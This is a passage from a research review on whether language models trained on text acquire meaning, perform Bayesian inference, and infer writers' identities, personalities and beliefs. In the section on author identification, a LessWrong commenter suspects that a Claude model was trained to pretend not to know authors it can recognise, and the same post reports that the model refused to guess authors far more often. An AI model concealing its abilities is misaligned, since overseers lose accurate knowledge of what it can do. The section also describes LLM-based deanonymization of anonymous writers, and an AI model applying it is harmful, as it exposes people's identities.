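The words in a simple programming language can be as interchangeable as the words for temperature. A robot might have one command for turning left and another for turning right. If programmers use the two equally often and in the same ways, swapping them throughout the code would leave its statistics unchanged. It would be impossible to tell from any amount of such code which command turns the robot left, but one example of a command, with the robot's direction before and after, would be enough.

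In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a model on a million small programs for steering a robot around a grid. Several pairs of grids, written as text, preceded each program and showed the robot's surroundings before and after it ran. The model learned only to predict the next token. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for a new set of grids 92.4% of the time.

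Jin and Rinard then applied a simple classifier to the model's internal numbers while it was writing. The classifier could work out where the robot would be partway through a program and which way it would be facing, although the training text never showed these intermediate positions. The classifier became more accurate as the model improved.

The classifier itself might have learned from the commands how the robot moves. To check, Jin and Rinard invented an alternative meaning for each command and trained new classifiers to track the robot under those meanings. If the model had stored only the list of commands, a classifier should have been able to learn either set of meanings. The new classifiers did worse, so the model's internal numbers apparently held something closer to the real meanings.

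Jin and Rinard's model does not pass the test as Bender and Koller set it, because the test excluded sample inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller did accept that a learner might pick up the meaning of Java from the unit tests in code on GitHub, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. But they thought its developers would first have to give it the ability to recognise and interpret such tests. Jin and Rinard's model was not given this ability and was trained only to predict the next token. However, every program in its training text came with examples in a fixed format, which are much easier to exploit than tests scattered through real code.

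The result matters more for actual text-only predictors than for the strict test. Ordinary text has many passages that work like unit tests. Manuals show the output of the commands they explain, and recipes describe how the dough should look when it is ready. A predictor trained on these passages has more than bare form in one sense, though all of its input is still text.

### Words and photographs without pairs

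In Bender and Koller's other test, a model has huge collections of English text and photographs, but nothing that connects the two. It must answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

In a 2023 reply to the octopus test, Søgaard argued that a system could make the connection by itself. He imagines a radio, equipped with a language model and a single-pixel camera, learning what colour words mean. From talk programmes, it learns that people use "violet" and "purple" in very similar ways and "yellow" and "turquoise" in less similar ones, and it uses these similarities to build a map of the colour words. If this map has the same shape as the camera's map of the colours, the radio can align the two. This works as long as the words are spaced unevenly enough that the maps fit in only one way, which is the condition that the four temperatures had to meet.

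Søgaard also points out that the octopus is better connected to the islands than Bender and Koller intended. It receives messages in real time, so it could notice that one word appears mainly in the morning and another mainly in winter. He thinks the requests about the catapult and the bear test experience rather than language, since many fluent English speakers couldn't give useful advice about a coconut catapult.

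He tested his idea with BERT, which learned from text, and a model that had learned to classify photographs. He fitted a simple transformation from the image model's vectors to BERT's, using a small number of matching pictures and words, then tried it on pictures he had not used. For 68% of them, the right word was among the 100 nearest out of 79,059, whereas guessing would succeed about once in 790 attempts. Larger language models did better.

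But he used matching pairs to find the transformation, and Bender and Koller had ruled those out. The experiment supports Michael's prediction that the octopus, once ashore, would recognise lavender after seeing a few other colours, but it doesn't show that the octopus could do so without any examples.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason to expect that no examples would be needed. It proposes that as models of text and models of images improve, they come to represent things in the same way, because the same world produced both kinds of data. To measure this, the researchers took about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar representations in a vision model. They did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched.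 The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten.

Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.01, so the two kinds of model do share something. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. In a set of only a thousand varied pictures, a model might also find a picture's neighbours just by recognising that it shows an animal. Distinguishing a jumping dog from a sitting one would require agreement on much finer details.

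In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match category names to pictures without any paired examples. Their method makes one table of how similar the pictures in each category are to those in the others, and another of how similar the category names are. It then looks for the matching of names to pictures that makes the two tables agree best. Even ten categories allow more than 3.6 million matchings. The method found correct matches in many cases, particularly on small sets of categories the researchers had chosen for their distinctive patterns. They say only that a picture classifier built this way is better than trivial.

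Jha and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They learned to translate one model's vectors into another's without any matching examples, and in the best case they matched more than 8,000 shuffled items perfectly. However, both models in that case had learned from text, so the result is mainly evidence that models trained on similar text end up with similarly arranged vectors.

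Matching names to a few categories of pictures is still far from counting the jumping dogs, which also requires a system to connect the structure of a sentence with the arrangement of things in a scene. But these results are evidence against the claim that the information is absent from text. At least in favourable cases, patterns in language are lopsided enough for a system to line them up with pictures without being told which word goes with what. A text-only predictor may have learned patterns that would fit the visible world, but it can't line them up with that world without the pictures.

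The same idea lies behind translation without translated examples, which Bender and Koller conceded might count against their conclusion if it became accurate enough. A program learns word vectors for each of two languages separately, then aligns the two sets. Søgaard reports that such methods often build bilingual dictionaries with a precision above 85%. This is good evidence that the relations between words rule out nearly all the wrong assignments when there is a second language to compare. It does not answer Newman's objection for the two languages taken together, because an English word and its French translation could both be reassigned to the same wrong object.

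### Knowing about pain and being in pain

It is possible to know how pain relates to other things without being in pain, for example that a burn usually hurts more than a scratch and that people with toothache can't sleep. It is also possible to predict what someone in pain will say without feeling it. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know where it hurts and what the patient will ask for, but not know what it feels like.

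The research on blind people and colour mainly concerns how experiences relate to other things, and it suggests that language conveys these relations well, with gaps in the finer detail. The ratings in Xu and colleagues' study are closer to predictions of what people say. When the researchers asked models how much they experienced something by sensing or moving, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it instead. A model could answer that question perfectly by predicting human reports. The tests with programs and photographs concern the connection between words and things, and a system could pass them without feeling anything.

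None of these studies tests whether a system has experiences. Harnad says it feels like something to understand "the cat is on the mat", and that ChatGPT lacks both this feeling and any direct contact with cats. But he admits nobody knows why feeling should be necessary for anything people do. If a robot could see, handle and talk about cats exactly as people do, we could not explain what the feeling of understanding would add to its abilities.

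Some people can understand others' pain quite well without having felt any. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve patients who had been unable to feel pain since birth. The patients recognised pain in people's faces about as readily as other participants did. But when they watched films of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower than other people did and disagreed more with each other.

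That may be a fair guide to what would be difficult for a text-only predictor. If a woman writes, "My head is splitting, can we do this tomorrow?", a reader needs no experience of headaches to work out that she is in pain and wants to postpone a meeting. If she writes only that she slipped and landed on the edge of a stair, a reader who has done the same will remember how much it hurt. A predictor has to rely on what people have written about such falls. People have written plenty about them, but much less about sensations that few have had or that are hard to put into words.

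## Whether trained language models perform Bayesian inference

A predictor that has read thousands of accounts of falls could use them as the inferential view describes. It would start with an estimate of how badly people are usually hurt when they fall on stairs, revise that estimate as the woman's message went on, and use it to predict her next words. Some people who call language models Bayesian mean that the models do this. Others mean only that Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction, or that trained models' predictions come close to it. A model could predict as well as Bayes' rule allows without representing any hypothesis about the woman.

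### Why the best prediction is Bayesian

In the earlier example about physicists, an equation came next with probability 0.3. Suppose a program gives the equation a probability of q. Its average score, where lower is better, is:

average score = −0.3 log₂ q − 0.7 log₂ (1 − q)

The average is 1.10 bits if q is 0.1 and 1 bit if q is 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when q is 0.3. A program therefore can't improve its average score by exaggerating or hedging.

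The same is true with any number of possible tokens. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the program's, the program's average score exceeds the best possible one by:

Σ p log₂ (p / q)

This excess is never negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. Setting x to q/p, multiplying by p and summing over tokens gives Σ p ln (q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p). The right side is 0 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The excess is the left side with its sign reversed, so it is at least 0, and it is 0 only when q equals p for every token.

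The 0.3 came from Bayes' rule, as an average over physicists and other people weighted by their posterior probabilities. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove that the prediction with the lowest expected score is always an average of this kind. The prior here is the proportion of physicists in the training text. They add that the proof applies to every type of network, so it can't show that any particular network can reach the minimum.

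### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this as an inference about what type of document the text comes from. Biographies tend to give a name and then a nationality, so each example is further evidence that the text follows the pattern of a biography.

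Such evidence accumulates quickly. If each example is twice as probable under the right document type as under a rival, ten examples reduce the rival's relative probability by a factor of 1,024. But no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps between examples can be evidence against the right type. Xie and colleagues prove that a model that fits its training text perfectly will still make the best predictions, given enough examples, if the right type occurred in training and each example provides more evidence for it than the jumps can cancel.

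"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested the Bayesian account on artificial documents of five types. With 64 examples in the prompt, a small transformer (the type of network behind GPT and most current language models) gave the right answer 60% of the time with 4 layers and 85% with 16. Networks could not learn from the examples if their training text had only one document type, or if the prompt followed a type they had never seen. The Bayesian account predicts both failures, because a network trained on one type has nothing to infer, and a type missing from training has no prior probability.

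Other results fit the account less well. An older type of network, the LSTM, was right 96% of the time, although it predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer. A good training score therefore doesn't guarantee good inference from text unlike the training text. Rearranging four examples also changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Order matters within documents, so even an ideal predictor's answers might depend somewhat on it, but probably not that much.

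### Small tasks with a known answer

Xie and colleagues measured how often a network answered correctly, which it can do even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues used tasks simple enough to calculate the correct probabilities, then compared the network's probabilities with them.

In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. Every sequence uses a new code, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, too many for a network to memorise. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain possible for a new input, each with a probability of one quarter, so the correct uncertainty is 2 bits. The uncertainty in a small transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average, compared with 1.85 bits for a plain feed-forward network of about the same size.

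The transformer could have done this without considering trillions of codes. Excluding the outputs that have already appeared gives exactly the same probabilities. Similarly, a running tally would have been enough in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia.

A second task is harder to solve with a shortcut. A hidden process moves among five states and emits one of five symbols at each step, with probabilities that depend on its state. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires updating the probability of each state after every symbol. Agarwal and colleagues found that the transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 symbols, the length used in training. Over 50 symbols, its error was only 0.029 bits, compared with about 0.4 for the feed-forward network. This suggests that the transformer had learned a way of updating that works at any step, not a fixed routine for 20 symbols.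 They also trained a version whose top two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. This version did well over 20 symbols, but its error over 50 was 1.79 bits.

Each sequence in this task begins with a header that gives the probabilities for that process. The network therefore only has to infer the current state, not how states produce symbols. A text-only predictor would have a similar advantage if every letter began with a full account of how the writer's moods affect her choice of words. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the network learned to predict the next symbol or the hidden state. If it learned to predict the hidden state, it had information in training that no text-only predictor gets.

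### Beliefs inside the network

Accurate probabilities don't show how a network computes them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activations of transformers trained only to predict the next token in sequences generated by processes with hidden states.

One simple process they describe emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 0 should expect a 1 next with probability 2/3, because the 0 is twice as likely to be the fixed one as the random one. If another 0 follows, the first must have been random, and the next digit is certain to be 1. A *belief state* is the reader's set of probabilities for where the process is in its cycle.

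Different belief states can give the same forecast for the next digit. Before seeing anything, the reader should expect a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. After "01", the probabilities are again equal, but the reader now knows that the next digit is the random one and that a 0 will follow it.

For their first experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process with three hidden states whose correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They used linear regression to estimate the correct belief state from 64 numbers inside the network, and the estimates reproduced the fractal. The method also worked on inputs they had not used to fit the regression. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fractal disappeared.

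Their second process emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-digit forecasts much less well (R² of 0.31). So the network kept information about the hidden state that would affect later digits but not the next one. This is the best evidence from these small tasks that a network trained on prediction can represent hypotheses about what produces its data.

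Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule. They also point out that infinitely many hidden processes could generate the same sequences, and they expect a network to learn the belief states for the simplest one. For the honest speakers and the deceivers who say the same things equally often, the simplest process would have no separate state for deceivers, so a network could represent it perfectly without representing anything about honesty.

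### Where language models fall short

Each network in these experiments learned one kind of artificial sequence. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested general-purpose models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, for a property that Bayesian predictions must have (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, 2024).

The property, which statisticians call the *martingale property*, is that imagining more evidence should not, on average, change one's mind. In the physicist example, the posterior probability was 1/3. An equation would raise it to 7/9, and anything else would lower it to 1/7. Since an equation has a probability of 0.3, the average is (0.3 × 7/9) + (0.7 × 1/7) = 1/3.

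Falck and colleagues gave each model 50 tosses of a simulated coin, some of them biased, and had it continue the list. The order of coin tosses doesn't matter, so a Bayesian's average forecast should stay the same however long the imagined list grows. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more of them drifted outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on invented medical records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

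Falck and colleagues have good evidence that the models they tested don't treat data such as coin tosses as a statistician would, but a predictor of human writing has some reason not to. A list of tosses on a web page may stop or change format, and people who invent tosses tend to avoid long runs of heads. The researchers accept that even a small chance of departing from the task adds up over a long list. A chance of 1% per toss would reach 22% after 25 tosses and 63% after 100. They therefore concentrated on short lists, where many of the failures still occurred. They also suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tosses. If so, those results are weaker evidence against text-only predictors than against assistants. However, GPT-3.5 did best on the bell curve.

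*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to inferring what someone wants. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. There are 624 possible users, who differ in how much they care about features such as price and the number of stops. After each round, the researchers measured how often the model correctly predicted the user's choice among new flights. They compared the results with those of a program that applied Bayes' rule to all 624 users. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

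| Who recommends the flights | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Program applying Bayes' rule | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the users' actual choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's answers | 57% | 76% |

According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Neither 30 rounds of interaction nor instructions to reason step by step helped much. Models that had only been through pretraining, the case closest to a text-only predictor, did not do much better.

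People did badly too, so a low score is weak evidence that a system can't work out what others want in ordinary life. But Gemma did not improve over five rounds, which suggests that predicting text had not given it a general tendency to update on evidence. Training on the Bayesian program's answers largely produced that tendency, and Qiu and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to choosing hotels and shopping online. Although the program's answers were often wrong in the early rounds, training on them improved Gemma more than training on the users' actual choices. The researchers had expected this, because the program's guesses reflect the strength of the evidence so far. Gemma could therefore learn to approximate the program's calculation, but its original training had not led it to do so in this task.

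More recent work also finds partial success. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares changes in models' beliefs during games with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. The models' updates are approximately Bayesian at first but become less so as the interaction goes on. In one task in *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models adapt too little to the evidence, while larger ones can adapt too much when the evidence is lopsided. A weakness over long sequences matters for the inferential view because a good Bayesian would learn most about a writer from a long record of their writing.

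### A program that performs the inference explicitly

Researchers can write a program designed to infer beliefs, rather than train a network and hope it learns to. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) presents one that judges statements about what the player of a simple computer game believes. The player moves through a maze to reach one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and the keys are hidden in boxes.

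The program lists every allowed combination of the player's goal, the boxes' contents and the player's beliefs about those contents. For each combination, it calculates how likely the player would be to make the moves seen so far, and then applies Bayes' rule. If the player walks away from a box, for instance, the program lowers the probability that she thinks the key she needs is inside. A small language model's only role is to translate English statements into formulas. "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key" becomes the claim that she assigns a probability of at least 30% to a red key being in box 3.

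About 200 people watched the games and rated such statements. The program's ratings correlated with their average ratings at 0.76. GPT-4o reached 0.52 at best, when it was given a picture, a description of the moves and examples of human ratings, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.23. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to statements that people considered unlikely. The correlation was 0.10 for a version of the program that assumed the player always knew where the keys were, so allowing for ignorance and mistakes was essential.

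The comparison somewhat favours the program, because Ying and colleagues chose thresholds such as the 30% to fit the human ratings. The language models also date from 2024, and newer ones might do better. The evidence is the player's movements, not anything she says or writes. Still, the study shows that explicit inference about beliefs requires a list of possible beliefs and a theory of how beliefs lead to actions. The researchers had to supply both, just as Frank and Goodman had to supply the objects and the meanings of the words in their game.

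### From small tasks to real authors

Nobody has such a list for people who write real text. The maze program evaluated between 120 and 5,940 combinations per game and took up to 20 seconds to process one move. Ying and colleagues say it does not scale readily to large sets of possible beliefs. A writer's beliefs, aims and feelings could combine in far more ways, and they affect her words less directly than a wish for a key affects someone's path through a maze.

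Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so a language model could only represent a compressed version. They don't know what the compression would discard. Training presumably preserves whatever affects the most text, so the model may keep a writer's general attitude but lose her reason for it. The sentiment neuron fits this guess, since nearly every sentence of a review depends on whether the reviewer liked the product.

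The small tasks are therefore good evidence that a system trained on next-token prediction can represent the hidden causes of its data. They are much weaker evidence that a language model infers what a particular author believes, because the small networks were trained on huge numbers of sequences from one kind of process, while a language model may see a given combination of beliefs and circumstances only once. The flight task shows that large models can fail to make an inference that a smaller model can learn from suitable examples.

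Shai and colleagues suggest treating each user as a separate hidden process and predicting how quickly a model's forecasts improve as it reads more of that user's text. But the forecasts would also improve if the model had picked up only the user's vocabulary and favourite topics. A better test would use people or characters whose beliefs the researchers know, and change those beliefs while keeping the wording almost the same.

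## What language models have been found to infer about people

To test a model's inferences about real writers, researchers need to know the truth about those writers. A writer's name or home town is fairly easy to find out, her personality is harder, and what she believed or intended when she wrote a particular sentence is very hard. Many studies of beliefs and intentions therefore use invented characters, whose thoughts the researchers can decide.

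### Traits and identities of real writers

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 66% for the largest Llama 2 model and 51% for the smallest. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). It was right about location 86% of the time, without a list of options. Even after commercial software had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right.

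The researchers had no independent record of who wrote the comments. They decided on the correct answers by reading the comments themselves, using a search engine for difficult cases, and left out any answer they were unsure of. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful readers about writers whose comments revealed something about them. GPT-4 had been through post-training, but the task mostly required general knowledge found in text, such as where people make hook turns.

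Models can also make claims about people without good evidence. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system built on GPT-4 that produced an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests whether 12 newer models make claims about users that the conversation does not support.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had better evidence of the correct answers because they used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, then had a system of several language models search about 89,000 accounts for each person's. When they set the system to guess only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compared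 lists of attributes such as cities and employers, found 0.1%.

These people were probably easier to identify than most because they had not tried to hide. Lermen and colleagues also think the models rely on clues that a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is the cost. The system did much better with more clues. In a test on people who discussed films in several Reddit communities, it matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten, at 90% precision.

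Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, without web search or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Their strongest evidence comes from 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviewers' names were never public, but one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, had them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. A random pick from the list of all 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

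A model might identify a paper's authors by knowing who works on which topic. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the main text and was asked directly who wrote it. Some of the improvement may come from asking a different question, and some from authors citing themselves. In a set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of the others.

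But recognising a writer is different from working out what she is like. A person can recognise a friend's letter from its phrasing without knowing why the friend wrote it. Fable 5.2 did well mainly with people whose writing was probably in its training data. The researchers asked it how familiar it was with Reddit usernames, then gave it each user's comments five times. It was right all five times on 92.7% of comments by the most familiar users, but on only 0.4% of comments by completely unfamiliar ones. By contrast, GPT-4 had no prior information about the Melbourne commuter in particular, so it had to reason from general knowledge about cities.

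The reasons a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words from an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the author. It also identified her from a school progress report and an old college application essay. But its explanations were often nonsense. For example, it said it attributed a film review to her partly because people in the effective altruism movement love the film. Desai and colleagues had a model with web search check the factual claims in such explanations, and it judged 96% of them supported. That makes the explanations more accurate than Piper's experience suggests, but even a true claim about an author may have played no part in identifying her.

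The ability to identify authors from their writing probably comes from pretraining. Web pages often give an author's name beside the text, so recognizing the author helps a model predict the page. Post-training may hide this ability. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to guess authors far more often than Opus 4.7 had, and never named the post's writer when it did guess. One commenter thought Anthropic had trained the model to pretend not to know. Another pointed out that Opus 4.8 was also worse at unrelated tasks. These tests were informal and run by only a few people, but they show why a model's failure to name an author is weak evidence that it can't.

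### Personality

Personality is closer to a speaker's mental state than a name or home town is, because it includes how trusting or anxious the person tends to be. Researchers usually compare a model's ratings with people's own answers to a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These answers don't depend on readers' impressions of the person, though people may be wrong about themselves.

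The early results were modest. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.29 between people's questionnaire scores and ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means the ratings account for about 8% of the differences in people's scores. According to the published version, the models had up to 200 Facebook updates from each of 1,000 users. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found no correlation above 0.27 when three models read transcripts of interviews about stressful experiences. The ratings were inaccurate even though the models gave nearly the same ones each time they read a transcript.

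Two studies in 2026 had better results. In one, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate people's personalities from video diaries or from recordings of whatever was on their minds. Without special training, the models agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as friends and family typically did in earlier research. University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than those closest to you, but later says that the study did not test this. The models' ratings also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health, which is some evidence that the ratings measured more than how people describe themselves.

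The other study, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), used the stress interviews again. GPT-5 mini still did poorly when simply asked for personality ratings. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews together with the speakers' questionnaire scores. On the remaining interviews, its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

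The trained model's success suggests that the transcripts held much more information about personality than the untrained models extracted. But the speakers came from five groups, including firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis. If these groups had different average scores, the model could have done well partly by recognising which group a speaker belonged to. Either way, it needed examples labelled with personality scores, which a text-only predictor rarely gets.

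### What characters in a story believe

Psychologists use the *false-belief task* to test whether children can attribute beliefs to others. In a written version used with language models, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The correct answer to what she believes is in the bag is chocolate. To answer correctly, a reader must distinguish what is true in the story from what Sam has had a chance to learn. The researchers designed the story to have this answer, so it doesn't depend on a hidden fact about Sam that every competent reader might miss.

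Trott, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?*, used the false-belief task to study how people learn to reason about other minds. If children learn this largely from hearing people talk about minds, a system that learns only from language should be able to learn it too. The researchers wrote short passages in which, for instance, a man puts a book in one place and a woman moves it, with or without his knowledge. They then compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two places with the answers of more than a thousand people.

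GPT-3 answered correctly about three quarters of the time, compared with about 83% for people and 50% for guessing. GPT-3's probabilities did not fully explain how people's answers changed depending on whether the man knew that the book had moved. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language explains part, but not all, of the human ability. GPT-3 had also seen far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. However, its results give only a lower limit on what language can teach, since a better learner might get more from the same text.

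Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that newer versions of GPT-3 solved most of the standard theory-of-mind tasks. Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read, or when she had filled the bag herself.

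Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a child answers ten familiar multiplication questions correctly but thinks that 12 × 13 is 25, she has probably memorised the ten answers. The argument is good when the failures are systematic, as the ones he found seemed to be. But people also miss details in stories that look familiar, so some of the failures might come from inattention to one word rather than an inability to reason about beliefs.

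Kosinski's later version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with versions in which the character knew the truth, and a model passed only if it got every version right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered the false-belief items almost perfectly, as people did.

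Developers have since replaced all the models in these results. Post-training and exposure to published tests could explain GPT-4's success, as with the bear request in the octopus test. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) returned to the original question in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, testing 41 models whose weights are public. About a third were sensitive to what the character knew, and larger models were more likely to be. None fully accounted for people's answers. So a model can learn to predict text well enough to write fluent sentences without developing this sensitivity.

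### Using a belief after stating it

Knowing what someone believes is useful mainly for predicting what they will do. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used everyday stories to test these two abilities separately. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Models are asked whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable.

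GPT-4o was right more than 95% of the time about what characters like Mary knew. But it predicted their actions correctly only 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and judged correctly whether their actions were reasonable only 15.3% of the time. It tended to treat Mary as foolish for buying mouldy crisps, although it had correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould. When the researchers reminded it of its earlier answer and prompted it to reason about Mary's state of mind, it got more than 90% of both kinds of question right. So it could make the inference but usually didn't unless prompted. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did much better on both kinds of question than GPT-4o did without prompting, but not as well as on what Mary knew.

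Later work found similar gaps. Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish predicting what a partner will do from adapting to it. In repeated games such as rock paper scissors, a model could often predict the move of a partner with a simple strategy but then fail to choose the move that would beat it. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark*, tested models in a word game that requires players to track what others know. On some tests, newer reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than older models.

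These findings bear on Andreas's second claim, that a model's representation of a person affects its output as the person's actual state would. A model that correctly answers a direct question about Mary's beliefs must represent them in some form. If the same model predicts that she will report the mould, that representation isn't affecting the prediction the way her beliefs would affect her actions. A text-only predictor meets people's actions in stories far more often than it meets quiz questions about their beliefs, so predicting actions is more relevant to the inferential view.

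### Irony, hints and indirect requests

In one item from a standard test of hinting, George arrives at Angela's office after a long, hot drive. When she starts talking about business, he interrupts to say how long and hot the journey was. Asked what he means, most people answer that he wants a drink or a rest. Strachan and colleagues, whose study had 1,907 human participants in total, gave such items to people and to the three models. GPT-4 scored higher than people on hints and irony, while Llama 2 scored lower than people on both. The researchers had written new items for the published tests, so the models could not have remembered all the answers.

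GPT-4 did much worse at recognizing social blunders. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa visits and says she hopes Jill will replace those horrible curtains. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it nearly always chose correctly. They concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference but avoided committing to an answer, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported claims. Llama 2 appeared to beat people on the same test, but it kept answering that the speaker didn't know even when the researchers changed the stories so that the speaker probably did.

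Post-training could explain much of language models' success at understanding hints and irony. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could tell that "I wore gloves" means no in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" People were right about 86% of the time. Without worked examples, models with only pretraining were right little more than half the time, close to chance. Models also trained on examples of following instructions did far better, and GPT-4 matched people when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

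This is some of the best evidence against attributing a chatbot's grasp of hints to text prediction alone. But pretraining presumably supplied the knowledge that post-training taught the model to apply, since a short course of post-training can't teach a model what gloves have to do with fingerprints. A pretrained model also won't necessarily follow a test question with a correct answer, as GPT-2's reply about the president in 1880 showed.

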